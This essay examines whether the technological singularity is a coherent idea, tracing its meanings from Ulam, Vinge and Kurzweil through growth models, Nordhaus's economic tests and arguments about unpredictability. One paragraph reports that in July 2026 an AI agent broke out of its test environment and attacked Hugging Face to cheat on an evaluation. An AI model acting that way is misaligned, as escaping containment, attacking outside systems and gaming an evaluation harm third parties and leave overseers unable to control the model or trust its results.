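# Is the Technological Singularity a Coherent Idea?

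## Where the word came from and how its meanings multiplied

The technological singularity, often just "the singularity", is a hypothetical turning point caused by advances in technology, especially artificial intelligence (AI). People who use the term agree on little else. Some mean a period of ever faster technological change. Others mean a date beyond which nobody living before it can predict events, and others mean a feedback process in which intelligent machines design even more intelligent ones. Is there one idea here to believe or reject?

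In 2026 the heads of several AI companies announced that the singularity had begun, and some researchers replied that it had not. TechCentral's *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun* (2026) reported that "nobody is arguing from a shared definition, because there isn't one." Part of the trouble is that the word already had several meanings in mathematics and physics before anyone applied it to technology.

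### Singularities in mathematics and physics

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function is undefined or goes to infinity. The function 1/x has one at x = 0. Its value is 1 at x = 1, 10 at x = 0.1 and 1,000 at x = 0.001, and it rises above any given number as x gets closer to zero from the positive side. At x = 0 the function has no value, because division by zero is undefined. The function continues on the other side of zero (at x = −0.1 it is −10), and the formula fails only at that one point.

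Mathematicians also use the word more loosely. The function |x|, which removes a number's minus sign, has a corner at zero, where its slope jumps from −1 to +1. The function has no slope at that point, but nothing becomes infinite. Vinge (2005), the mathematician and science-fiction writer who did most to spread the term, had this looser sense in mind when he explained the name in slides for a talk. He compared it to a place where "some regularity property is lost", not necessarily one where anything becomes infinite. The Oxford researcher Sandberg complained in *An overview of models of technological singularity* that the name had led people to assume an infinity somewhere in the theory and to dismiss the whole subject as unphysical.

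In physics, the standard example is a black hole, which has two parts that are easy to confuse. At the centre, Einstein's equations for gravity give infinite density and stop describing anything; the essay *Is This the Singularity?* likens this to dividing by zero. The event horizon is farther out. No light escapes from inside it, so nobody outside can observe what happens there. The equations work normally at the horizon, and a traveller falling into a large enough black hole would cross it without noticing anything unusual.

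Writers have taken different things from these images: a quantity that goes to infinity, a place where the known rules fail, a limit on what outsiders can see, and a line one can cross without knowing it. A technological singularity could have any one of these four features without the others.

### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The word entered discussions of technology in 1958, when the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam published a memoir of his late colleague John von Neumann. Ulam recalled a conversation about how the accelerating progress of technology seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", past which human affairs as people know them could not continue. His sentence does not mention thinking machines. It is a paraphrase, although later works, including Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*, print it as von Neumann's own words.

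"Essential singularity" is also a technical term in mathematics. The function 1/x goes to infinity near its singularity, but near an essential singularity a function of complex numbers has no limit, not even infinity, and its values come arbitrarily close to every complex number. That would fit an unpredictable future better than one of runaway growth. But "essential" is also an ordinary English word, and we can't tell from one remembered conversation which sense von Neumann meant.

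In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion", in which a machine better than any human at intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, and so would design better ones. *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity* (Danaylov, 2012) points out that Good never used the word "singularity" for this.

Vinge connected the word with machines in the magazine *Omni* in 1983, where he wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a singularity "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". (Strictly, the black hole's horizon blocks the view.) The worry came from a problem in writing fiction. Vinge remarked that a writer who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible.

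Ten years later, at a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, Vinge gave the idea its best-known form. In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, Vinge (1993) wrote that the creation of entities with greater than human intelligence would cause the coming change. Such entities might arise in four ways: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so, very close links between people and computers, or biological improvement of the human brain. Vinge quotes Ulam but departs from von Neumann, who seems to have been thinking of "normal progress, not the creation of superhuman intellect". For Vinge, "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity"; without it the world would get only a glut of technical riches that it never properly absorbed. By 1993, then, the idea's focus had already shifted from the speed of change to the kind of intelligence that would cause it.

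Vinge still used the word in more than one sense. Superhuman intelligence is central to his account, but he also describes progress speeding up as each generation of minds creates the next on a shorter time scale, and he defines the singularity as a point where old models fail and "a new reality rules". Superhuman intelligence can be read as the cause and the other two as its effects. Sandberg lists the essay among the works that use several meanings at once, and notes that such elements are likely to occur together but need not.

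The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil popularized the term in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), which defines it as "a future period during which the pace of technological change will be so rapid" that it transforms human life irreversibly. This definition describes a period rather than Vinge's point, and it relies on the pace and depth of change without mentioning superhuman minds. Kurzweil did expect machine intelligence to reach the human level around 2029 and people to merge with their machines around 2045. Danaylov judges the definition "not entirely consistent" with Vinge's. Later summaries have blurred the difference. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes Kurzweil's version as an unmistakable break after which nobody can predict technological progress, which is much closer to Vinge's.

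The word then took on other meanings. According to Transpolitica, Singularity University, which has offered courses since 2008, uses it to mean little more than the disruption of one product by another that improves exponentially, as when digital photography displaced film. Others use it for the moment a machine becomes self-aware. Michael Anissimov, a writer on the subject, objected in the article *Why Confuse or Dilute a Perfectly Good Concept* that the original idea was greater-than-human intelligence accelerating progress, and had nothing to do with life extension, nanotechnology or flying cars.

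### The word in 2025 and 2026

Until recently, nearly everyone placed the singularity in the future. But in June 2025, OpenAI's chief executive wrote in a short essay, *The Gentle Singularity*, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started" (Altman, 2025). The rest of the essay is much calmer. Altman wrote that the singularity "happens bit by bit", that technological progress is "one smooth curve", and that in the 2030s people will still love their families and swim in lakes. He described AI's growing role in AI research as "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", meaning a process in which AI systems build their own better successors, but added that this role was not the same as a system rewriting its own code unaided.

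A smooth curve can contain a horizon, because physically a horizon has no bump to mark it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later developed the comparison, according to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* He said that someone who falls into a black hole crosses the horizon and is cut off for good, while everything still seems the same as before. But Altman's essay leaves out the other part of the image, that nobody can see past an event horizon. He goes on to forecast systems with novel insights for 2026, robots doing real-world tasks for 2027, and abundant intelligence and energy for the 2030s.

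In January 2026 Elon Musk said that "we have entered the singularity". In May Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, closed Google's developer conference by placing humanity at "the foothills of the singularity", which suggests that the singularity is still ahead. The phrase was deliberate. Hassabis told Albergotti (2026), in *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’*, that there had been a debate over whether to end that way. Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) connects the phrase with Hassabis's forecast that artificial general intelligence, AI with the full range of human mental abilities, could arrive in four years or sooner. At Stanford in June, Hassabis predicted that in ten years people will realise that the foothills are where they were standing (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026).

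In July an OpenAI agent broke out of its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. Within days Altman said on a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity," and Musk posted something similar. In August Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, told investors in a letter that the world had entered the singularity on January 1st, though they conceded that the term was "fuzzy and perhaps overworked". *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) reports the commercial evidence that Stripe provided: new sign-ups had risen 50% in a year, and incorporations through its service for founding companies had more than doubled.

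Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, gave the most explicit definition of the group in October, in a lecture at the annual meeting of the International Monetary Fund. *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun* (Clark, 2026) defines the singularity as AI speeding up science and technology so much that people struggle to keep up. The lecture cites AI's solutions to long-standing problems in mathematics, viruses that researchers designed with AI, and AI systems that run laboratory equipment. Clark quotes Vinge in support, including the line about greater-than-human intelligence driving progress. But Clark's claim is that the acceleration has begun, and a test based on pace alone is closer to von Neumann's idea, as Ulam reported it, than to what Vinge called the essence of the singularity.

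Those who replied used other tests. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a singularity would require AI that sets its own goals and can sustain itself, and that the Hugging Face agent was only pursuing a task people had given it. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, quoted in Shivam's *AI singularity explained*, said that "rapid progress is not itself the singularity". Growth in Stripe's customers, however large, would not meet Jackson's test, and his point about goals does not rebut Clark's claim about science. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained that none of the executives had defined the term, which is a fair criticism of most of them but not of Clark.

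Some disagreement remained even when people shared a definition. TechCentral put the question to two South African experts, the investor Steven Boykey Sidley and the computer scientist Benjamin Rosman. Both accepted recursive self-improvement as the measure, but only Sidley thought it had started.

### Nine meanings and seventeen definitions

Attempts to sort out these usages are older than the present quarrel. Sandberg collected nine meanings from the literature:

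1. Accelerating change: technology grows exponentially, that is, at a constant percentage rate, or faster still, and the economy and society change with it.
2. Self-improving technology: better technology speeds up the development of technology that is better again.
3. Intelligence explosion: smarter systems improve themselves and so produce yet more intelligence, in a strong feedback loop.
4. Emergence of superintelligence: technology creates minds that are smarter than human ones.
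5. Prediction horizon: rapid change or superhuman intelligence makes the future impossible to predict from what people now know.
6. Phase transition: life or society shifts to a new form of organisation.
7. Complexity disaster: growing interconnection brings rising payoffs and rising instability, until a crisis after which events must follow a different pattern.
8. Inflection point: growth follows an S-shaped curve, and the singularity is the moment when it stops speeding up and begins to slow down.
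9. Infinite progress: the rate of progress in some field reaches infinity at a finite date.

Sandberg adds that few people, if any, find infinite progress plausible. It is also the only one of the nine meanings whose definition requires a mathematical singularity in the strict sense. Phase transition, complexity disaster and inflection point are also minor meanings, but each has serious proponents, and they show how broadly the word is used.

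The idea of a phase transition comes from physics, where water turns to ice at a definite temperature. The systems theorist Valentin Turchin described "metasystem transitions", in which separate systems join under a new level of control, as single cells once joined into multicellular organisms. Francis Heylighen, another systems theorist, expects people and their technology to form a global superorganism in a similar way. Humanity giving way to artificial successors would also count as a phase transition. Sandberg cautions that the transition is undefined without a detailed model of the parts, so it is hard to say what would show that a society had gone through one.

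This sort of transition does not require acceleration. Sandberg gives a simple model in which human intelligence stays at a constant level X while machine intelligence starts at a level a and grows by the same amount b each year. The machines reach the human level after (X − a)/b years. With X = 100, a = 10 and b = 2, that takes 45 years. Their catching up might still come as a shock, because people notice differences in intelligence much less when those differences are far below the human level.

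Complexity disaster is the gloomiest of the nine, and it does not involve superhuman intelligence. Sandberg associates it with Didier Sornette and Geoffrey West, who study growth and crises in economies and cities. *Models of a Singularity (extended abstract)* (Sandberg, 2011) summarises a model of cities in which resources go partly to upkeep and partly to growth. Economies of scale make the model's solution approach infinity at a finite date, but a shortage of resources interrupts growth before then. Innovation can lift the limit, but growth then leads to another crisis, and the crises come faster and faster. Sornette and a co-author treat the infinity as an idealisation which, in nature, would "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime".

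The inflection-point meaning, which Sandberg traces to the forecaster Theodore Modis among others, nearly reverses the usual one. Suppose there is a ceiling K on what anyone can know, and that knowledge X grows at a rate proportional to X(K − X). If K is 100, that product is 900 when X is 10, 2,500 when X is 50, and 900 again when X is 90. Growth is fastest at the halfway mark, which is the singularity on this definition, and then slows. Vinge's 1993 essay describes a future that fits this definition well, in which computer hardware becomes very powerful and then levels off, nothing ever "wakes up", and people look back on a golden age that was also the end of progress. Vinge was describing a world in which the singularity fails to happen, but under the inflection-point meaning, the levelling-off would mean that it had already happened.

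Danaylov's list is longer and looser. It runs from an 1847 editor's alarm at a calculating machine, through the novelist Samuel Butler, Alan Turing and the Unabomber Ted Kaczynski, to a seventeenth entry that invites readers to supply their own definition. The number of entries overstates the disagreement, because only about half of them state what a singularity is. Good is included although he never used the word, and several other people's quoted passages don't mention it either. Bostrom's entry defines superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. The entries that do define the singularity still differ. The futurist John Smart, for example, defines it as a permanent phase change in technological development and expressly rejects the view that people today could not comprehend what follows. Danaylov himself concludes that nobody really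 knows what the singularity is, and that people use the term to show, or hide, their ignorance.

Most of the debate, however, concerns three families of meaning: accelerating change, the prediction horizon, and an intelligence explosion that leads to superintelligence. Sandberg singles out these three and credits the division to Bostrom and to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who in 2007 described them as three schools of thought. Kurzweil is the leading figure of the first, Vinge of the second and Good of the third, though Danaylov would put Vinge in the third as well. Within each family, people can still disagree about whether the change begins in one machine or across the whole economy, whether it takes hours or generations, and whether "the singularity" means an event or the process around it.

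## The singularity as ever faster growth

A savings account that pays 2% a year earns more interest each year, so its growth accelerates in dollars but stays constant as a percentage. People who define the singularity as accelerating change often don't say which kind of growth they mean. This matters because some kinds of accelerating growth reach infinity on a particular date, while others have no special date.

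### Three growth curves

Let x be the amount of something, such as knowledge, computing power or people, and let dx/dt be the speed at which it grows. Exponential growth follows dx/dt = k·x, where k is a fixed percentage rate. The solution is x = x₀·exp(kt), where x₀ is the starting amount and t is the time elapsed. The doubling time is constant (about 35 years at 2% a year), and x is finite at every date.

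The inflection-point meaning of "singularity" is based on logistic growth, an S-shaped curve that follows dx/dt = k·x·(1 − x/K), where K is the ceiling. Growth is almost exponential while x is far below K.

In hyperbolic growth the percentage rate rises with x. A simple version is dx/dt = k·x^(1 + e), where e is a number that measures how strongly growth feeds back on itself. The percentage rate is then k·x^e. If e is 0, that is just k, and growth is exponential. If e is above 0, integrating the equation gives

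x = x₀ / (1 − e·k·x₀^e·t)^(1/e)

The bracket reaches zero at t = 1/(e·k·x₀^e), where x goes to infinity. Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, derives an equivalent formula for AI that designs better AI.

Suppose x starts at 1 and initially grows by 2% a year, so that k is 0.02. With e = 1, x reaches 2 after 25 years, 5 after 40 years and 50 after 49 years, and is undefined at 50 years. With the weaker feedback of e = 0.1, x approaches infinity as time approaches 500 years. The table compares this case with an exponential curve and a logistic curve whose ceiling is 100.

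| Years | Logistic (K = 100) | Exponential (e = 0) | Hyperbolic (e = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.67 | 2.72 | 2.87 |
| 250 | 60 | 148 | 1,024 |
| 450 | 98.8 | 8,103 | 10 billion |
| 500 | 99.6 | 22,026 | infinite |

After fifty years the three curves are within 8% of each other, so someone with slightly unreliable figures for that period could not tell which curve the world was following.

Growth can also be faster than exponential but slower than hyperbolic. Sandberg describes calculations in which the roboticist Hans Moravec let the percentage rate rise with the logarithm of x, which grows very slowly. The result is double-exponential growth, in which the percentage rate itself grows exponentially but x remains finite at every date. When Moravec used the square of the logarithm instead, x went to infinity at a finite date. So a small change in the assumed feedback determines whether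 the formula has a mathematical singularity.

### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, bases the singularity on the law of accelerating returns, which holds that evolution, whether biological or technological, uses the products of one stage to build the next, so each stage tends to take less time. A single technique, such as shrinking transistors, improves exponentially until it reaches its limits, and another technique then takes over. Kurzweil argues that success also attracts investment, which makes the exponential rate itself increase. The computer industry, for example, grew from a handful of projects in the 1940s to revenues of more than a trillion dollars by 2005.

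Kurzweil estimates that the rate of fundamental technical change doubles every decade, which would make it 1,024 times as high after a century. He therefore expects the 21st century to bring about 20,000 years of progress, measured at the pace of the year 2000.

These numbers are enormous but finite. Kurzweil writes that mathematically there is "no discontinuity, no rupture". The curve looks vertical only to people whose minds have not been enhanced. This makes his version consistent, but it raises the question of what determines when the break happens if it is only apparent.

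An exponential curve has no knee, although Kurzweil describes in his book a "knee of the curve" where an exponential trend becomes noticeable and soon turns explosive. A plot of 2^t from 0 to 10 seems to turn upwards at about 7, but if the plot is extended to 20, the turn moves to about 17. The writer Kevin Kelly criticised the book in an essay, *The Singularity Is Always Near*. In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, Kurzweil (2006) granted that an exponential "looks the same everywhere" and said that his intended metaphor was a black hole's event horizon, not a point of infinity.

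Kurzweil addressed the problem of dating the singularity by looking at consequences. When the early internet grew from 10,000 computers to 80,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. Its later growth from 10 million to 80 million followed the same curve but affected the world far more. This answer is reasonable, but it means that the growth curve alone cannot define the singularity. Kurzweil also needs to say how much impact is enough to count as one.

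Sandberg raises a different difficulty. In Kurzweil's equations, knowledge speeds up technology and technology adds to knowledge, but the resources society spends on computing grow at a steady exponential rate regardless of either. It isn't clear why that rate should be independent of knowledge. A society that knows more would probably be richer and could spend more on computing, and any such feedback would make the equations reach infinity at a finite date. In a discussion with Moravec and Vinge, Kurzweil tentatively ruled out such growth because infinite information seemed so unlikely. The feedback he describes therefore doesn't guarantee finite growth, which depends on his judgement about what is physically possible.

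### One list of milestones, three curves

Several charts in Kurzweil's book count down to the singularity by plotting milestones in the history of life and technology against the time until the next one. He calls the pattern exponential. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, checked the chart whose dates he could trace, a list of 27 milestones from the formation of the Milky Way to the internet that the physicist Theodore Modis had compiled. Korotayev turned each gap into a rate, so that a gap of 100 years became 0.01 milestones a year. The best fit was

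rate = 2.054 / (2029 − t)

where t is the calendar year. This is a hyperbola, and it goes to infinity in 2029. The fit is very close (an R² of 0.999, where 1 is perfect). A list of 20 events that the Russian physicist Alexander Panov had put together from entirely different sources gave nearly the same formula, with infinity in 2027.

Korotayev is right that the chart is not exponential. But the close fit may come more from how people choose milestones than from history. Suppose someone picks events that happened 8,000, 4,000, 2,000 and 1,000 years ago, each half as old as the one before. The gap to the next event is half the event's age, so the rate is always 2 divided by the age, which is Korotayev's formula with the present in place of 2029. People do tend to choose milestones this way, because they know more about recent events and find them more dramatic, a bias Sandberg warns about.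 Panov used other books, but he was looking back from the same century. The 2029 date also depends almost entirely on the last few milestones, since moving it by fifty years makes no visible difference to how well the formula fits an event two million years ago.

Korotayev himself thinks 2029 will probably bring an inflection point rather than infinite progress, with global evolution gradually slowing down afterward. The researcher interviewed in Technology Networks' *Have technological advances peaked* interprets the singularity similarly but dates it to 2018. On that view, the slowdown was already under way when the technology executives announced in 2026 that the singularity had begun.

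Modis fitted a logistic curve to his milestones. He assumed that the shorter the wait for the next milestone, the bigger the jump in complexity, and his best fit put the present about halfway up the curve. If so, change would be fastest about now and slow down afterward. D. J. LePoire, using a similar method for discoveries in physics, put the midpoint at 1925. Kurzweil replotted Modis's data and concluded that change was still accelerating. Modis objected to Kurzweil's method, to the claim that the lists behind the data were independent, and to the assumption of acceleration in general.

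Kurzweil answers the argument that growth will hit a ceiling by saying that each technology has its own S-curve and that a new one begins as the old one levels off. A series of S-curves can add up to an exponential, but it can also add up to one large S-curve if the successors become rarer or weaker. Kurzweil accepts that anyone extending a trend must check that the technologies needed to continue it exist and have enough room to improve. Modis has the opposite problem of justifying a slowdown, since the midpoint of his S-curve depends on how he measured complexity. The milestones can't show which curve is right, because the three men fitted an exponential, a hyperbola and a logistic curve to essentially the same list.

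### Breaks in the trend and growth without limit

The economist Robin Hanson uses "singularity" more broadly, to mean a sharp departure from earlier growth trends. According to Sandberg's summary, Hanson studied the world economy over the last two million years and found that three periods of exponential growth fitted the record better than a hyperbola. The economy doubled about every 224,000 years while people lived by hunting, every 909 years once they farmed, and every 6.3 years in the industrial era. Each transition took less time than the economy had previously taken to double.

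Growth became about 250 times faster with farming and about 140 times faster again with industry. Another jump in that range would give an economy that doubles every nine to sixteen days. This definition does not require growth to become infinite, or even to keep accelerating after the jump. But it also means the singularity would not be unique, because the shifts to farming and industry would count as earlier ones.

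The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones distinguish two ways growth could proceed after the break. In a Type I singularity, the growth rate rises without limit but output is finite at every date, as in double-exponential growth. For example, if annual growth is 2% now and doubles every decade, it will pass 60% after fifty years and eventually exceed any given figure, but output will still be finite in every year. In a Type II singularity, output itself becomes infinite at a finite date, as in hyperbolic growth.

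An economy could also change dramatically without either outcome. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews economists' models and concludes that fully automating production, so that machines can make more machines, would greatly raise the growth rate. If the new rate stayed constant, the change would be a singularity only in Hanson's sense.

### A population formula that reached its date

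The most famous hyperbola in this literature came with an exact date, which has now passed. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. Biologists often assume that crowding slows growth, which leads to a logistic curve and works well for fruit flies in milk bottles. Von Foerster and colleagues proposed that people are different because they communicate and cooperate, so that a larger population is better at overcoming hazards and grows at a higher percentage rate. They obtained

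N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the year. The formula missed the estimates by about 7% on average, and it makes the population double each time about half the remaining years have gone by. The year 2026.87 corresponds to Friday, 13 November 2026, with a margin of five and a half years either way. The tone of the article was playful (people would not starve, but "be squeezed to death"), though it also made a serious case for controlling population growth.

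The actual figures below are United Nations estimates.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.9 |
| 13 November 2026 | infinite | 8.3 |

For three decades, the world's population was larger than the formula predicted. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, points out that this was still true in 1994, halfway to the predicted doomsday. But by then the formula required growth of 3% a year, and the population was growing by about 1.5%. Its percentage growth had been falling since around 1970, and the total still fit the formula only because of the earlier lead. A total can therefore keep matching a hyperbola long after the process behind it has changed.

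The economist Michael Kremer's model, which Sandberg sets out, helps explain both the long fit and its end. More people produce more inventions, and more inventions allow the world to feed more people. As long as extra output supports more people instead of raising incomes, population grows at a rate proportional to its square, which is the case e = 1. In the 20th century, families in richer societies began to have fewer children, which was enough to break this loop even if technology kept improving.

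So the formula failed as a forecast, even though it had fitted almost two thousand years of data. Population growth did change, more than fifty years before the predicted date, so one could still defend the formula as Sornette defends such models, as a sign that the trend was about to change. But nearly every trend ends sometime, and any ending would confirm such a prediction, so it is of little use unless it includes when the change will come and what will replace the old trend.

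### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

The most thorough test of the idea on economic data is William Nordhaus's *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017). Nordhaus explains that rapid progress in computing does not necessarily speed up the whole economy, because production also needs labour, energy and materials. The effect depends on how easily firms can replace those inputs with "information capital", such as computers and software, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. If it is below 1, the scarce inputs become a bottleneck, and better computers eventually make little difference. If it is above 1, information capital accounts for a growing share of production, including the production of more information capital, so the growth rate keeps rising.

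Nordhaus simulated an economy with a fixed workforce, capital whose productivity rises by 10% a year, and an elasticity of 1.25. Growth exceeded the range of his chart after about 70 years. Capital ended up with nearly all the income, but wages were growing by 200% a year by year 80, because labour had a small share of a very large total. Kendiukhov notes that Nordhaus does not distinguish growth that reaches infinity at a finite date from growth that never does. In Nordhaus's equations the growth rate rises exponentially and is finite at every date, so he tests for a Type I singularity.

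He then looked for six signs of it in American data, most of which ended between 2012 and 2015.

| Expected sign | Result |
|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour above 1 | Ambiguous: close to 1 |
| Rising productivity growth | Negative: it peaked in the 1950s and was about 1% a year in 2000–2014 |
| Rising share of income going to capital | Positive: up by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 |
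| Capital rising ever faster relative to output | Negative: the ratio had fallen slowly since 1960 |
| Rising share of information capital in all capital | Positive |
| Fast productivity growth that official statistics miss | Negative |

Nordhaus also needed a threshold, since growth in his model never becomes infinite, and he chose 20% a year. In the simulation, the economy reaches that rate when capital receives about 80% of income. If the recent trend continues in a straight line, this happens around 2100, give or take 20 years, and the trend in information capital gives an even later date. He calls such projections primitive, and a straight line is poorly suited to a process that is supposed to accelerate. The productivity result is stronger evidence against a singularity approaching at that time, because it does not depend on extrapolation. Kurzweil acknowledged the problem too. Foundation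 for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics revisited* quotes his 2024 book on the puzzling slowdown in measured productivity growth since the 1990s.

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* updates the exercise with 12 indicators, three of them from Nordhaus's list. The July 2026 edition found "no decisive evidence of transformation". Six indicators were neutral, including growth in output and in productivity. Real interest rates, electricity generation and two measures of information capital gave mild evidence. Only capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets counted as strong evidence.

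By the Lab's own description, both "strong" results continue old upward trends. Such series can score highly because the Lab compares recent values with what one would expect if each indicator had stopped trending in 2010. The Lab also dropped one of Nordhaus's signs, the ratio of capital to output, because theory does not settle whether it should rise or fall. Nordhaus expected it to rise, but highly productive machines might yield so much output that it falls. Defining the singularity as faster growth can therefore lead to opposite predictions, depending on the model used.

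### Which growth meanings are physically possible

Output or knowledge that becomes infinite at a finite date is mathematically consistent but physically impossible. Sandberg cites a physical limit on how much information a region of space can hold, which is roughly 10^43 bits for a one-kilogram object about one metre in size. Kendiukhov accepts that no AI could reach infinity and uses the infinite point to mark a change of regime. That is a legitimate use of a model, but "singularity" then refers to the change of regime, which still has to be defined.

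A quantity's growth rate can rise without limit without the quantity ever becoming infinite, but no physical quantity can grow this way forever. Even ordinary exponential growth cannot last. Since nothing travels faster than light, the volume of space a civilisation can reach grows at most with the cube of time. Between the 1,000th and 2,000th year of expansion, this maximum volume becomes eight times larger, while a quantity growing at 2% a year becomes about 400 million times larger.

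Greater efficiency can delay the limits to growth for a long time. Nordhaus calculates that the energy needed for a computation has fallen by a factor of about ten trillion since the ENIAC, a computer of the 1940s. The amount of information that can be stored does have a limit, but it is less clear that economic or cultural value has one, since value need not grow in step with matter or energy.

The three remaining growth meanings are consistent and physically possible. They are a long but temporary acceleration, as in Kurzweil's account, a jump to a new growth rate, as in Hanson's, and the turning point of an S-curve, as in Modis's. A temporary acceleration needs a threshold to count as a singularity. Nordhaus gives an exact threshold of 20% a year. Clark's 2026 test, that people struggle to keep up with science and technology, is much harder to measure because it depends on what people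 can follow as well as on the speed of growth.

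## The singularity as a limit on prediction

Fast growth can be easy to predict. Kurzweil extends smooth curves and attaches dates to them, and anyone who trusts the curves can do the same. People who follow Vinge use "singularity" to mean a prediction horizon, a point beyond which events are too strange to foresee, whether or not growth is fast.

### Vinge's argument in steps

Vinge did not number his steps, but the reasoning in his 1993 essay runs roughly as follows.

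1. People predict the future with models of the past, and in the past human minds did all the planning and inventing. Forecasters are in effect asking what minds like their own would do.
2. Technology will soon create minds far smarter than any human's.
3. Those minds will then shape events.
4. Nobody can work out what a far smarter mind would do.
5. So nobody living before that point can know what comes after it.

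The claim that nobody can work out what a far smarter mind would do rests mainly on an analogy. Animals mostly adapt at the speed of natural selection, which works through trial and error in the world. People can test possibilities in their heads and so, Vinge writes, solve many problems thousands of times faster. He thought that minds able to run such simulations much faster than people can would differ from people as radically as people differ from the lower animals.

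Speed alone would not be enough, though. Vinge calls a human mind that merely runs faster "weakly superhuman", and he doubts that a thousand years of sped-up dog thoughts would produce one human insight. He bases his best guesses about the future on "strong superhumanity", a different kind of mind that he admits is hard to describe.

The steps are consistent with one another, but the first is doubtful, because people don't always predict by imagining themselves in someone else's place. An astronomer can predict an eclipse by calculating orbits, and an insurer can estimate next year's car crashes without knowing what any driver will be thinking. A world run by superhuman minds might still be predictable in some of these ways.

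Yudkowsky (2007) separates a modest "core claim" from an ambitious "strong claim" here. The core claim is that smarter-than-human minds will make the future far weirder than most science fiction, a difference in kind and not just in gadgets. The strong claim is that the future will be "absolutely unpredictable". There are positions in between, and "unpredictable" can express at least four claims:

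- Total ignorance: nobody can assign useful probabilities to what happens after the singularity.
- Lost detail: people can foresee the outlines of what happens but not the particulars.
- Incomprehension: people could not understand events even while watching them.
- Declining reliability: forecasts still work, but less well than before.

### Can ignorance be total?

These claims got their most careful examination in 1998, in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson, 1998). Hanson invited 34 people to comment on the idea, and 13 did. Vinge replied, and two weeks of open debate followed on a mailing list for technology enthusiasts. An anthology later reprinted comments by eight participants, including Bostrom and Hanson (Brin, Broderick and colleagues, 2013).

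"Dan C." had already argued on the list that July that nobody could assign a probability to any action of a superintelligence unless physics ruled the action out. In *Re: The Singularity*, Hanson (1998) asked him whether he could calculate the temperature of a black hole, since other people can. Dan answered that he could look that up or ask an expert, but that there are no experts on what superintelligences want. That is a fair point, but only about what people know now. Hanson replied that even complete ignorance of a subject would not show that people couldn't learn something by working on it.

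Bostrom thought unpredictability should not be part of the definition of the singularity. He pointed out that the claim means people cannot know what the world would be like after the singularity, not just that they know little about it. Nobody would then have any reason to try to make the singularity go well, because nobody could anticipate what any present action would lead to.

The claim may still be true even if it is discouraging, but it conflicts with Vinge's own advice. He tells readers that they have "the freedom to establish initial conditions" and so to make the outcome less hostile. That advice makes sense only if some starting conditions make a good outcome more likely than others, which total ignorance rules out.

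On the physicist Michael Nielsen's account, people can predict something whenever they have grounds for giving different futures unequal probabilities. Before the American election of 1996, for example, nobody could be certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the evidence justified a high probability. Total ignorance, on this account, would mean giving all futures equal probabilities, but those probabilities depend on how one divides up the futures. If the options are that humanity survives or dies out, extinction gets a probability of one half. If someone splits survival into "on Earth" and "elsewhere", extinction drops to one third without any new evidence.

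A defender could avoid this by refusing to give any probabilities, but then could not even say that the future will probably be strange, and Vinge claims much more than that. He expects minds that communicate at very high bandwidth, can copy and merge parts of themselves, and need never lose most of what people value, such as knowledge and memory.

Nielsen also argued that science already rules out some futures. Relativity makes faster-than-light signals very unlikely, because they would allow messages into the past. In 1982 physicists proved that no device can copy an unknown quantum state, using only facts known since the 1920s. Computer scientists have proved that no conventional computer can efficiently compute the output of every enormous logic circuit from a compressed description. A superintelligence would face the same limits. Nielsen conceded that these may not be the most interesting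 constraints, and he was unsure whether anyone could say much about politics or society. These few exclusions still refute the claim that we can know nothing about the future after a singularity, but they don't show how people would live in it.

### The chess player's forecast

Yudkowsky's argument for the strong claim uses chess. He argues that to know where Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion in 1997, would move, you must play at its level. LessWrong's *event horizon thesis* generalizes the argument. If you could always predict what a superintelligence would do, you would be a superintelligence yourself. Since humans are not superintelligences, they cannot always predict what one would do.

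This is a good argument against predicting every move, since a player who could do that could play those moves. But a weaker player can still predict some things. Even a beginner can name the next move when only one is legal. More importantly, a weak player can predict that a stronger opponent will win.

Chess ratings show how the two kinds of prediction come apart. Under the standard Elo system, a player rated D points above an opponent should score on average

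1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

per game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. Equal players should average 0.5. A lead of 400 points raises the figure to 0.91, and a lead of 800 points raises it to 0.99. As the gap grows, the weaker player finds it harder to guess the moves but safer to bet on the result. Superior intelligence can therefore make some things more predictable.

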